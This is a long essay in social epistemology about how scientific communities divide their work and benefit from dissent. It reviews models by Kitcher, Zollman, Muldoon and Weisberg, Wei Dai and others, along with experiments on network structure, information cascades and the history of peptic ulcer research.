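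Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, use a version of this model that shows the size of the effect. The stronger programme succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) if it has n people, and the harder one with probability m/(m + 50) if it has m. With 100 scientists, the best split is 70 to 30. If each scientist earned credit for what they added to their own programme's chance, even if the other programme succeeded first, only about 39 would join the stronger one. The priority rule moves people in the right direction, but in this example it may not move them far. If the stronger programme won half of the races in which both succeed, about 43 people would join it, and it would have to win 92% of them to attract 70.

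Splitting barely helps here, however, since the community's chance of a discovery is 0.92 at the best split and 0.91 if everybody joins the stronger programme. Hedging adds little when one approach is very likely to work and the other would mostly repeat its discoveries. Variety helped more in Kitcher's molecule example because even the better method failed half the time.

The rule can also fail. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines several ways in which competition for credit could lead far more scientists to join a single programme than would be best.

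### What scientists would have to know

These models assume that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how each project's chance of success depends on that number. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested both assumptions by simulating 500 scientists who earned credit for what they added to a project's chance of success. The scientists chose between an easy project and a harder one that needed more people. When they could see what everyone was doing, most worked on the harder project, as they should have. When each could see only about a third of the others, most chose the easy one. When each could see less than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder project. This happened because a scientist who sees only a few of the people on the easy project overestimates how much she would add to its chance of success.

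Scientists could try to estimate the total from the colleagues they know. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt this would work, because people mostly know others who work on similar problems, and few could say how many scientists are active in their field.

Mistakes about the projects themselves did less damage. In another simulation, the scientists could all see one another but disagreed about how easy each project was. Even when the typical error was as large as the true value for one of the projects, only 7% of them ended up in the wrong place. This rose to nearly 12% when one project was much easier than the other. In a community of 50, however, even small errors misplaced about 17%.

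Muldoon and Weisberg also combined the two kinds of ignorance. With moderate limits on what scientists could see, the split was worse than under either kind alone. But when they could see very little, their differences of opinion improved the split, because some of them wrongly thought the harder project was easy and worked on it. So mistaken disagreement can restore some of the variety that a community loses when its members don't know what the others are doing.

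Muldoon and Weisberg also question whether a method has a real chance of success that scientists could know. Phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain chemical reactions, so its real chance was zero. A figure such as 0.3 can only describe how willing people are to bet on a method, and different people will bet differently. Kitcher had already replied to a similar objection. He argued that scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are using a method, or that a method won't get anywhere without more people. His probabilities idealise these judgments, just as philosophers idealise judgments about evidence when they assign probabilities to theories.

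Rough judgments are probably enough to make some people leave a crowded field, but that doesn't mean the resulting split is a good one. In his lecture *The Social Structure of Science* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013), the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson warned that most models of this kind explain only how something is possible, and that philosophers were still far from being able to base good science policy on them. Muldoon and Weisberg prefer to model scientists who change projects as results come in, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman's network models describe communities that learn this way.

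### When credit goes to the wrong people

Scientists who hope for credit also need some confidence that they will get it. In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but her criticism had no effect at the time. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and got the credit. Rubin and Schneider argue that this can happen without anyone breaking the priority rule, because people credit the first discoverer they hear about. In their simulations, news of a discovery spreads faster from well-connected scientists, who tend to come from groups that have been in the field longer.

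When newcomers chose programmes partly by how often people like them had recently got credit there, the community quickly moved away from the best split of 70 to 30. In this example, a shift of 20 people either way would lower the chance of a discovery by only half a percentage point. The effect could matter more if the neglected approach is the one that works. People who expect to be overlooked have less reason to take up that approach.

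The assumption that a second discovery is worth nothing also has a problem. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, points out that the first discovery can bring the whole benefit only if it is sound. Only about 39% of the published psychology experiments repeated in one large project gave the same result. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen could confirm only 11% of 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research, and other researchers had cited the unconfirmed papers about as often as the confirmed ones. A community that rewards only the first result may spread its members over many projects and still have too few people checking any of them.

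### Where the second approach comes from

Kitcher's assumption that the two methods can't both succeed makes variety look more valuable than it usually is. He says the assumption only simplifies the algebra, and the best split does stay nearly the same without it. If the methods succeed or fail independently, about 54 of the 100 chemists should use X-rays instead of 53. But their chance of success falls from 0.795 to 0.65, which halves the gain from splitting. If model-building can work only when X-rays can too, the chance stays at about 0.50 however the chemists divide. Two research programmes that rely on the same false assumption share a risk of failure.

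Both models also start with two approaches already available. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that creating new theories uses the same labour as developing old ones, so a community that only develops old ones will run out of alternatives. Scientists may have good reason not to work on new ones. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf found that if a theory becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, a community can get stuck with an inferior theory even after the evidence has turned against it.

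In the 2014 model, scientists can invent new theories. The value of a contribution to a theory rises with the number of people who currently hold it, because they can specialise and share tools, and falls with the number of contributions already made to it. If A people hold a theory and have made P contributions, the next contribution is worth (A + 1)^α/(P + 1), where α measures how much scientists gain from working on the same theory. A contribution to a brand-new theory is always worth 1. Suppose α is 2 and ten scientists each make one contribution per round to the same theory. After one round, another contribution is worth 11, so hardly anyone has a reason to start a new theory. After 12 rounds, it is worth 1, the same as a contribution to a new theory. In the simulations, scientists repeatedly gather around a theory, use up its easier problems and move on to another. Nobody has to show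 that the old theory is false for them to leave, because they move on when further contributions to it are worth less.

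## Whether the hedge needs real disagreement or only different actions

Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists all agreed that X-rays were the better method, but more than a third of them still built models. Their community got the benefit of variety without disagreeing about the evidence. This is the most serious objection to the idea that dissent works as a hedge, because a group is protected when its members do different things, and people who share every belief can arrange to do that.

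In a 2014 online discussion, one writer defended diversity of opinion as risk management, because it stops people from committing all their resources to one idea that turns out to be wrong. Another replied that one person can manage risk the same way without holding contradictory opinions, as an investor does by owning many different shares. The first writer answered that risk management isn't only about money, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

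The nesting example shows that agreement can produce a good hedge. Someone who owned all the nests and knew that three generations in four are sunny would put three quarters of the nests in the valley. If each nest had its own owner, who chose whichever site seemed better, the same split would require a quarter of the owners to believe, wrongly, that rain is more likely than sun. Nothing ensures that the right number of owners would make this mistake, whereas a shared belief about the odds leads directly to the right split.

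One person can also match the betting market with its 100 stubborn traders by dividing her confidence evenly among their 100 probabilities. A society whose members all did this would learn as much from the results as the market did, but its members would have to agree that they were unsure.

A funder can hedge by spreading its money across several worldviews even if all its staff agree. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has argued for doing this in its own giving. It says that spreading the money can do more good on average if it is very uncertain which worldview is right and each offers strongly diminishing returns. Otherwise, there would be a case for putting all its money behind the worldview it finds most plausible, if it didn't mind the risk of achieving nothing.

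### Wei Dai's case for a spread of confidence

Even if people who agree could hedge by acting differently, Wei Dai (2010) argued in *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality* that real disagreement motivates people to do so. Almost every scientific idea has turned out to be wrong, he wrote, including very good ones such as Newton's theory of gravity. So when someone proposes an idea that isn't obviously crazy, some people should develop its applications while others look for its flaws. People who are overconfident in the idea are keen to develop it, and people who doubt it too much are keen to find its flaws. People whose confidence matches the evidence will do too little of both, because knowledge is a public good, and those who produce it do the work but share the benefit with everyone.

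Wei Dai's other reason is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic partly by whether one believes its conclusion. Even when the evidence supports an important idea with probability 0.999, it may be worth having several people search for hidden flaws. People who are almost certain of the idea will probably search less well than sceptics, even if they try equally hard. This argument applies even to altruists, provided they are human, whereas the public goods argument applies to self-interested agents however rational they are.

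To illustrate the first argument, Wei Dai imagines 100 ideally rational agents who all think an idea has a 0.99 chance of being true. If it has a flaw, one agent could find it at an expected cost of $1, and knowing about it would be worth $10 to each of them. Since there is only a 1% chance of a flaw, a check is worth 10 cents to each agent and $10 to the group. The group would gain from a check, but no agent will do it because it costs more than it is worth to them individually. An agent who irrationally gave the idea only a 0.8 chance of being true would value the check at $2 and carry it out.

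The arithmetic is right. The doubter expects to gain a dollar, but the evidence implies that he loses 90 cents on average and that each of the other 99 agents gains 10 cents.

A mild doubter would not help, because at these prices an agent checks the idea only if his confidence in it is below 0.90. He has to think a flaw at least ten times as likely as the evidence suggests. Too many doubters would also be a problem, because ten separate checks would use up the whole $10. If the doubters knew about each other, each would prefer to leave the check to someone else.

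The example doesn't cover the case where there is no flaw to find. The checker can't know whether there is one, so he has to decide when to stop. Suppose a flaw, if there is one, turns up at a random point, on average after $1 of searching. For the group's sake, someone should search until the remaining chance of a flaw falls to 0.1%. This takes about $2.31 and would find 90% of flaws. The doubter gives up after about 81 cents and would find only 56%. He would search for as long as the group would like only if he started out thinking the idea was more likely false than true.

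The example also assumes that his doubt affects nothing else. Someone who underrates a sound theory may refuse to use it, or may persuade others not to. It also requires the doubter to keep doubting even though 99 equally able agents disagree with him. If he gave their opinions much weight, his confidence would rise above 0.90 and he would stop checking.

Wei Dai claimed only that it can't be right to aim straight away for a state in which everyone agrees on everything. He thought people's actual spread of confidence might be too wide even for the group's purposes. One commenter doubted that individual errors would often happen to serve the group's goals, and expected most of them to be errors for the group as well.

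### Lots, rotas and confined doubt

Other commenters looked for ways to get the check without the mistaken belief. One held that a rational agent can do anything an irrational agent does by mistake, if it is the best thing to do. Another suggestion was for each agent to roll a die and check the idea if the die shows a one. With a 100-sided die, one agent does the check on average, but 37% of the time nobody does. A 43-sided die would produce more duplicate checks but raise the chance of at least one to 90%, and the group would gain about $6.72 on average. A rota would guarantee exactly one check and gain the group $9.

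Wei Dai's example assumes there is no government that can cheaply collect taxes or enforce contracts, so his agents can't use such arrangements to solve the public goods problem. A commenter pointed out that even the die requires coordination, since each agent accepts the risk of having to do the work only because the others accept it too. An agent who secretly refuses to roll the 100-sided die saves a cent on average. Her refusal slightly lowers the chance that anyone finds a flaw, but this costs her only about 0.04 cents, so every agent has a reason to refuse.

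However, the same commenter added that real people can coordinate. Universities pay salaries and journals assign reviewers. In the example, any arrangement that costs less than $9 to run is better than no check and doesn't require anyone to be wrong.

Another proposal was that scientists learn to be irrationally sceptical only while looking for flaws, or that institutions keep their scepticism from affecting other decisions. Commenters compared this to courts, where prosecution and defence argue opposite sides and someone else decides, and to peer review, where a reviewer can be a little more sceptical than usual. Another suggestion was that an organised group could give each member different unlikely theories to consider. The whole group would consider a theory only if its probability passed some threshold, and everyone could keep the probabilities that the evidence supports.

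These proposals deal with the public goods problem better than with belief bias. A salary can get a believer to look for flaws without making her good at finding them. One commenter who didn't believe in homeopathy said he could still recognise bad arguments against it. For example, some sceptics say that if homeopathy worked, all water would heal people, since it contains traces of nearly everything. This ignores that homeopaths dilute and shake their solutions in a series of specific steps. He recommended examining each argument separately instead of always thinking about the conclusion. His example shows that people can find flaws in arguments for things they believe, though not that they find as many as an opponent would.

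### Working on a theory without believing it

Philosophers of science distinguish believing a theory from pursuing it, which means working on it. A community therefore seems able to divide its work without dividing its beliefs, because everyone can believe the better-supported theory while some people pursue its rival.

Kitcher accepts the distinction but doesn't think it solves the problem by itself. The distinction requires one rule for belief and another for pursuit, and the second rule needs a justification. If you believe the better-supported theory because you want to have true beliefs, you should work on it for the same reason, since working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead you to more falsehoods. Pursuing the weaker theory makes sense only when you consider other scientists. Kitcher therefore separates the wish to have true beliefs oneself from the wish that the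 scientific community, including its future members, should have them. Scientists who cared mainly about the community would agree in advance that some of them might have to pursue an inferior theory, or even believe it, and that any of them might be chosen.

So dissent in belief isn't necessary, but people still need a motive to pursue ideas they don't believe. The prize gave Kitcher's selfish chemists that motive, and a prize would also work for Wei Dai's agents. If whoever found a flaw received a little more than $90 from the others, checking would be worth more than $1 to any agent who gave the idea a 0.99 chance of being right. The group could afford the prize because knowing about the flaw would be worth $1,000 to it, though someone would have to collect the money.

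Magnus (2014), in *Science and Rationality for One and All*, gives two reasons to doubt that pursuit without belief is enough. Scientists who stay agnostic about their theory might not work on it vigorously enough. They might also be agnostic in name only. A scientist who has equipped her laboratory for one approach, and filled it with postdocs who share its assumptions, may never have occasion to act on any others. Arguably, someone who always acts as if a theory is true believes it. But if so, a community can produce real dissenters just by assigning people to an approach for long enough.

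Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks proved in *The Independence Thesis* (2011) that a group can succeed even if none of its members would succeed alone. In their model, each scientist repeatedly chooses an action, such as testing one of several theories. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Results depend partly on chance, so no finite record shows for certain which action is best. A method succeeds if the scientist's chance of choosing a best action approaches one over time.

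Suppose each scientist has a favourite theory. At stage n she tests it with probability 1/n, and otherwise she tests whichever theory has done best so far. She can get stuck if she works alone, because she may never try anything else if her favourite does well at the start. But if every theory is somebody's favourite, someone keeps going back to the best one. Her colleagues see the results and start testing it more often, their colleagues learn from them, and eventually everyone tests a best theory almost all the time.

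Methods that work for one person can also fail in a group. Suppose a scientist tests a random theory at stage n with probability 1/n when she works alone, but with probability 1/n³ when she has colleagues to learn from. Over 1,000 stages, she averages about 7.5 random tests alone but only about 1.2 with colleagues. If everyone cuts back like this, the group may settle on an inferior theory. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' *independence thesis* is the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals.

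In this model, a scientist's favourite theory is just one she returns to now and then. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues deliberately leave beliefs out. They point out that a scientist who tested every theory in turn forever would learn which was best but still waste most of her time, like a geologist who kept using theories on which the Earth is 8,000 years old. Because the model assumes nothing about beliefs, it supports assigned dissent as much as real dissent, and the group could choose each member's favourite by lot.

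They also limit the thesis by proving that a group will find a best action if each member's method would lead her to one whatever methods her colleagues used. Stubborn favourites can therefore make up for weak individual methods, but a group of sufficiently robust learners doesn't need them. Both results concern the infinite long run, so they don't show how quickly either group would learn.

### What an individual should believe

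Conciliation means moving your belief toward that of an equally competent person who disagrees with you. Its defenders argue that the disagreement is evidence you have made a mistake. If everyone follows this advice, dissent disappears. But Matheson (2014), in *A Puzzle About Disagreement and Rationality*, notes that psychologists have found that groups with dissenting members are better at reaching accurate beliefs.

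Matheson thinks there is no conflict, because "What should I believe?" can mean either what your evidence supports now or which belief would serve your inquiry best in the long run. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Earl Conee, a scientist named Sue has an illness that is almost always fatal, and she knows that believing she will recover would slightly improve her chances. Her evidence suggests she will probably die. But if believing she will recover helps her live, she can go on to learn many other things, so the belief could even increase her knowledge in the long run. Matheson leaves open which question matters more.

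The philosopher David Christensen likewise allowed that some inquiries might go best if investigators had irrationally high confidence in their pet hypotheses, but he insisted that this wouldn't make their confidence rational. On this view, dissent can benefit a society even when it is irrational.

Catherine Elgin makes the stronger claim that it can be rational to keep a disputed position for the community's sake. Klaas Kraay explains and defends this claim in *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*. Elgin's example is Jack, a palaeontologist who becomes convinced that he should conciliate and gives up every claim that other experts dispute. He then has very few premises left to reason from. If all palaeontologists did the same, their field would be left with a "sparse and moth-eaten fabric of cognitive commitments". When the evidence is equivocal and both sides are competent, it may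 be better for both to keep their positions, because developing a position is a way of testing it.

Elgin's argument is strictly about what people should *accept* rather than what they should believe, since she thinks we have no more choice about our beliefs than about our height. To accept a claim is to be willing to use it as a premise in reasoning or as a basis for action when the aim is to learn something. Two palaeontologists could give a claim the same probability while one accepted it and the other accepted its denial. So if the argument works, it justifies lasting differences in how people reason and act, which they could have without disagreeing about how likely anything is.

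Kraay considers the objection that people could get the same benefits by merely entertaining a view. He replies that in experiments, groups with genuine dissenters have done better than groups with an appointed devil's advocate, which suggests that a stronger commitment is needed. But the genuine dissenters in such experiments believe what they say, so this evidence goes beyond what Elgin's argument requires and supports dissent in belief at least as much as it supports acceptance.

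Kraay thinks the strongest objection is that people can't know whether their own steadfastness will help. They would have to predict its effects on themselves, their opponents and everyone either side influences, and they might lead the whole community in the wrong direction. They could look for precedents instead. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, had his students wash their hands before delivering babies, and cases of childbed fever fell dramatically. He stood firm against the medical opinion of his time, and medicine eventually benefited. But whether a new case is enough like his may be just as controversial as the original question. People also remember Semmelweis because he was right, so we can't tell from cases like his how often standing firm helps.

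Kraay argues that requiring such knowledge of individuals is too demanding, and suggests evaluating rules instead. On this proposal, the best code of rules is the one that would do most for a community's knowledge if nearly everyone in it adopted the code, and people may stand firm when that code allows it. Such a code might allow people to stand firm only when the evidence is equivocal and their view is reasonably plausible. Setting the standard of plausibility would be difficult, because it has to exclude absurd views but admit strange hypotheses that might turn out well.

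Magnus argues that two scientists with the same evidence can rationally believe different things because they weigh the possible errors differently. Suppose the evidence gives each of two incompatible hypotheses a probability of 0.4. For Jane, correctly believing the first hypothesis would be three times as good as wrongly believing it would be bad. If being wrong counts as −1 and being right as 3, her expected gain from believing it is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, so she does better to believe it than to stay agnostic. Sarah has the same preferences about the second hypothesis, so she does better to believe that one. If they both stayed agnostic, they would avoid error but give up the chance of being right.

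For Magnus, only the gains from being right and the losses from being wrong should count. Jane's desire for the hypothesis to be true is irrelevant, since believing it for that reason would be wishful thinking. She must also be honest about the evidence, including any results that count against her. Even under these rules, someone with strange enough values could believe almost anything. Magnus admits that there is no formal test for crazy values, just as there is none for crazy beliefs.

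In this example, Jane and Sarah differ in belief but already agree on the probabilities, so they have nothing to correct by conciliating. They could keep disagreeing without either misjudging the evidence. Magnus's argument is therefore the best defence of real dissent among people who reason well, at least for those who think belief is more than a degree of confidence.

### How conciliation can mislead a group

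A group may care more about avoiding false beliefs or more about not missing true ones. A criminal jury requires unanimity because it is worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. An anti-terrorist police unit might treat a threat as real if even one member believes it is, because ignoring a real threat is worse than responding to a false alarm. In *When Conciliation Frustrates the Epistemic Priorities of Groups*, Skipper and Steglich-Petersen show that conciliation can undermine both policies.

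Suppose each of ten jurors has a 70% chance of judging correctly, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. In Skipper and Steglich-Petersen's simplified model, a juror counts as believing that the defendant is guilty if they put the probability of guilt above 0.5. Five jurors put it at 0.9 and five at 0.4, so the jury isn't unanimous. The jurors then share these figures and average them, and all ten arrive at 0.65. The jury is now unanimous and convicts.

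The jurors have heard no new evidence about the crime. If guilt and innocence were equally likely to begin with, and confident jurors are no more accurate than hesitant ones, a five-to-five split leaves a 50% chance that the defendant is innocent. If all ten had independently judged the defendant guilty, that chance would be only about 0.02%. A unanimity rule is valuable because it normally requires something like those ten independent judgments. Averaging can likewise persuade the one worried officer in the police unit that there is nothing to worry about.

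The problem is less serious if confident people are more often right, and it arises less often if people move only part of the way toward each other. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen also suggest a solution that leaves conciliation in place. They distinguish a person's confidence from her *first-order judgment*, which is her view of what the evidence supports, setting aside others' disagreement. Suppose you think some weather data are strong evidence of rain, and a colleague you trust thinks they are strong evidence against it. You might lower your confidence in rain to about 50% and still report that, in your view, the data support rain. If jurors voted according to their first-order judgments, the vote would still be five against five, even though they now all had the same confidence. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen don't know how easy it would be to get people to report such judgments.

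*The problem of graceful deference*, a post about efforts to reduce the risks from AI, recommends a similar habit. It blames a shared failure in that field on people who adopted the opinions of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky or of their community. According to the post, they could have kept deferring as long as they said they were doing so. Listeners could then distinguish one person's opinion repeated many times from an opinion that many people had reached for themselves.

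Under either proposal, people can agree in belief without hiding how their separate judgments differed. Brian Hedden, in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, goes further, arguing that what a group ought to believe depends on the group's evidence, not on its members' beliefs. If he is right, dissent in belief is useful to a group only if it helps the group collect evidence or interpret it correctly.

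### Doubts that nobody would assign

There is some evidence that real disagreement helps. Kraay cites the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that a group solves problems more efficiently if each member looks mostly for arguments for one solution and the others test them. He also cites the philosophers Hallsson and Kappel, who surveyed experiments on motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to support a conclusion one already believes or wants to believe. They found that motivated reasoning can make people better at finding reasons for their own view and criticising reasons against it. When both sides take part in a discussion, the group considers a wider range of reasons and keeps the best ones. Its members tend to form better-supported beliefs than people who reason alone or who agreed from the start.

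This research supports real dissent more directly than the arguments about dividing work do. But motivated reasoning can also come from wanting a conclusion to be true. A defence lawyer who wants to win may find as many holes in the prosecution's case as someone who believes the defendant is innocent. So the research doesn't rule out assigned dissenters, provided they care about the result. The benefit also depends on people eventually giving up the arguments that fail.

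Assigned dissent has another limitation, which Wei Dai's example illustrates. His 100 agents would gain by appointing a checker only if they thought the chance of a flaw was above 0.1%. If they all put the idea at 0.9999 instead of 0.99, a check would be worth just 10 cents to the whole group, and they would sensibly appoint nobody. If they have badly overestimated the evidence, any flaw will stay hidden unless someone sincerely thinks they are wrong and looks for it. The society could require someone to check even ideas everyone regards as certain. It would then be paying people to search for flaws they didn't expect to find, and because of belief bias they would probably search less well than a real dissenter.

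## How long dissent helps a community learn

A community can overlook a good idea even if everyone in it judges the evidence fairly. People often hear others' conclusions without the evidence behind them, so a conclusion that many people repeat can look better supported than it is.

### Crowds that rely on a few people's evidence

In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman gives the example of a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing three marbles and telling the whole group which colour they think is more common. You are fourth, and you have drawn two blue marbles and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, so your draws together contain either three of each colour or four red and two blue. That is enough for you to say "red". The second person may have had a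 draw like yours and reasoned the same way, so their announcement adds little, and the third person's adds even less. Unless someone draws three blue marbles, everyone after you will say "red" for the same reason, and after enough announcements even three blue marbles won't change anyone's answer.

Economists call this an information cascade. A simpler version shows how often it goes wrong. Suppose everyone knows that two thirds of the marbles are one colour, each person draws only one marble, and people go by their own marble when the evidence is otherwise balanced. If the common colour is blue but the first two people draw red, the third person will say "red" whatever she draws, and so will everyone after her. A crowd of a thousand then knows no more than the first two people did. One crowd in five settles on the wrong colour, however large it is. If a hundred people showed each other their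 marbles instead, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

Following the crowd is reasonable for someone in the cascade, because she would be wrong a third of the time if she relied only on her own marble, and she does better by following. But if she announced her own marble anyway, she would give the people after her new evidence. Independent judgment is a public good here, much like the search for flaws in Wei Dai's example. Zollman reports that some people in experiments trust their own draw when they would do better to follow the others, which helps whoever comes next. However, people also fail to notice that announcements late in a cascade give them almost no new information.

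An endless line of ideal reasoners would escape a shared mistake if someone could occasionally get evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd, but real people may not. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) had 1,040 people guess which of two states was true, in 260 sequences of 40 guesses. Each participant saw some of the earlier guesses and got a private clue, which on its own was enough to be right 69% of the time. Participants had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess in half the sequences and a 75% chance in the other half. Some clues were very strong, so ideal reasoners near the end of the better-connected sequences would have been right about 97% of the time. The last eight participants in those sequences improved on the 69% by only 4.1 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in the sparser sequences.

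The participants seem to have treated the guesses they saw as independent, though many were based on the same few early ones. In another version of the experiment, the first 32 people saw only their own clues, so their guesses were independent. The last eight were then more accurate when they could see more of these guesses (72.5% against 68.2%). In the main experiment, limiting what people saw helped those late in the sequence but hurt those early in it, so the number of links made no significant difference to the average accuracy of all 40 people.

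### Doctors who stop trying the better drug

People who draw marbles get evidence whatever they believe, but doctors learn about a treatment only if someone prescribes it, and they mostly prescribe what they already think works best. Zollman's best-known model treats this kind of situation as a *bandit problem*. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler can find out how often a machine pays only by playing it.

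*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with two drugs. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug works slightly more or slightly less often, say 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and nobody knows which. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. In each round, doctors whose confidence is above 0.5 give the new drug to 1,000 patients, and the others prescribe the old one. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and updates her confidence by Bayes' rule. Doctors learn nothing from the old drug's results because they already know its success rate.

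Suppose the new drug really is better and cures 501 patients in 1,000 on average. By chance, about 46% of batches of 1,000 will still contain fewer than 500 cures. Now suppose five of ten doctors favour the new drug, with confidence between 0.52 and 0.59, and it cures 2,450 of their 5,000 patients. A result this bad or worse happens about 6% of the time. If all ten doctors see it, even the most confident of them drops from 0.59 to 0.49. Nobody prescribes the new drug again, so the doctors never get the evidence that would show they were unlucky.

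The same bad luck does less damage if the doctors form a circle and each sees only her two neighbours' results. The most confident doctor might hear about only 2,000 of those patients, 990 of whom recovered. Her confidence falls only to 0.57, so she keeps prescribing the new drug, and her later results may persuade her neighbours to return to it. In simulations with ten doctors, replacing full sharing with a circle raised the group's chance of settling on the better drug from 0.89 to 0.97.

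Zollman's doctors benefit from not all reacting to the same results. This is compatible with Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, in which scientists divided their work badly when they could see few of their colleagues, because those scientists needed to know who was working on what.

### When variety lasts too long

In a later version of the model, Zollman let scientists treat any success rate as possible for either of two methods. A scientist's starting belief works like a record of imaginary trials. If she begins with two imaginary successes and two failures, she expects the method to work half the time, and 460 successes in 1,000 real trials lower her estimate to 0.46. If she begins with 2,000 of each, her initial estimate is the same, but those 1,000 trials lower it only to 0.49. Zollman calls beliefs like the second one extreme because they are hard to change, even though the success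 rate they predict may be moderate.

Groups with weak starting beliefs did best in a circle, while groups with very strong ones did best when everyone shared their results with everyone else. Stubbornness kept the scientists from dropping a method too soon, and full sharing eventually gave them enough evidence to change their minds. Stubborn scientists in a circle did badly. They saw so few results that more of these groups still hadn't agreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds.

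Zollman concluded that a community needs *transient diversity*, meaning variety of belief or practice that lasts long enough to test the options and then gives way to agreement. Either limited information or stubbornness can provide it, but the two together make the variety last too long. The nesting animals needed permanent variety because the weather kept changing, but the success rates of the two methods are fixed. Once scientists have tested both methods thoroughly, those who still use the worse one achieve less and teach the others nothing useful.

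### How often fewer links would help

The better drug in these simulations is only a tenth of a percentage point better. Rosenstock and colleagues tried many other settings and ran the model at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors treating 1,000 patients each, the circle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when each doctor treated more patients per round and when the community was large. Fewer links therefore help only when the options are hard to tell apart, the community is small and data are scarce, and otherwise they just slow everyone down.

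The delay can be very long. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the group settled on the better drug 99.12% of the time under full sharing and 100% of the time in a circle. But the group took 20 rounds on average under full sharing and 1,977 in a circle. If one doctor in ten was still prescribing the worse drug during the extra rounds, the circle's slightly better chance of a right answer would take about 22,000 rounds to make up for the patients those doctors failed to cure.

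Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to recommend that people share less precisely when good data are hard to get. They suggest that communities could instead demand more data before dropping a theory, or have some members keep investigating both theories. Full sharing can even work better than limited sharing if scientists regularly try the option they think is worse. In simulations with eight such scientists, the circle did better when they tried the other option 5% of the time, but full sharing did better at 35%. These results count against restricting communication but not against transient diversity, which Rosenstock and colleagues think a community needs in all the models they discuss.

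### What happened to the bacterial theory of ulcers

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers. Since the nineteenth century, some researchers had blamed bacteria and others stomach acid. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. On the usual account, his study persuaded nearly everyone to abandon the bacterial theory for about three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease. Zollman suggested that the theory might have succeeded sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study.

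In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the text of 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Acid came up in 145. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Most researchers had apparently given up on bacteria before Palmer's study.

They had other reasons to do so. Early supporters of the theory had blamed the wrong bacteria, and later researchers couldn't replicate their findings. In one influential version, the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and its author recommended removing the infected parts. Surgeons had some success treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Ulcers also became common among soldiers in the Second World War, which led many doctors to blame stress.

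The search covered only English-language papers in one medical database, and it can't show how far Palmer discouraged the few researchers who still took bacteria seriously. But the case fits Zollman's model poorly for another reason. The doctors in the model go wrong through bad luck, which more data would correct, whereas Palmer used the wrong method. Another thousand biopsies with the same stain would probably have misled him again, so someone had to question the stain itself. Radomski and colleagues point out that the more people read a flawed study, the more likely it is to be criticized. Two researchers had already warned about the stain in a paper that Palmer cited.

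Radomski and colleagues doubt that other clear examples will be easy to find. When some scientists reject a good theory too early, others usually keep defending it, and the result is a controversy. Zollman's model still shows how too much communication could mislead a community, but there is little historical evidence that it often does.

### Experiments with people in networks

Many problems have far more than two possible solutions, and people search for a better one by making small improvements to the one they have. This is like climbing in fog, where someone who only walks uphill may end up on a low hill, unable to see a higher one nearby. If everyone copies the best solution so far, they may all end up on the same low hill.

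Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested this with 180 data scientists in eight pairs of competitions. Seven pairs had groups of ten, and one had groups of twenty. Both groups in a pair had the same data and the same starting points. In one competition, for example, participants chose which of 14 variables to use to predict a company's weekly sales, which allowed 16,384 models. In each of 15 rounds, they could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's model. Participants in one group saw the group's four best models, while those in the other saw only the models of their four nearest neighbours.

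After the first round, the fully connected groups were doing 69% better on average, because their members had quickly copied the best models. By the end, the sparsely connected group had found a better model in all eight pairs. If the networks made no difference, one type of group would win all eight less than 1% of the time. The sparse groups' best models were 20% better on average, and four of these groups found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. Participants in both kinds of group tried new models equally often, but those in the sparse groups searched in more places.

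The software sent participants back to their previous model whenever a change made it worse, so they couldn't pass through a worse model to reach a better one. People with more freedom may not need a sparsely connected network to keep them trying different things. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) reviews other experiments with mixed results. In a game where players combined ingredients into better and better potions, more than half of the partially connected groups avoided getting stuck on one line of recipes, but none of the fully connected groups did. But in a large experiment by Mason and Watts, fully connected groups did best even on complex problems, because their members kept trying different things. A later experiment found that players who knew what their neighbours were doing avoided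 repeating it, much as Kitcher's prize-seekers spread out on purpose.

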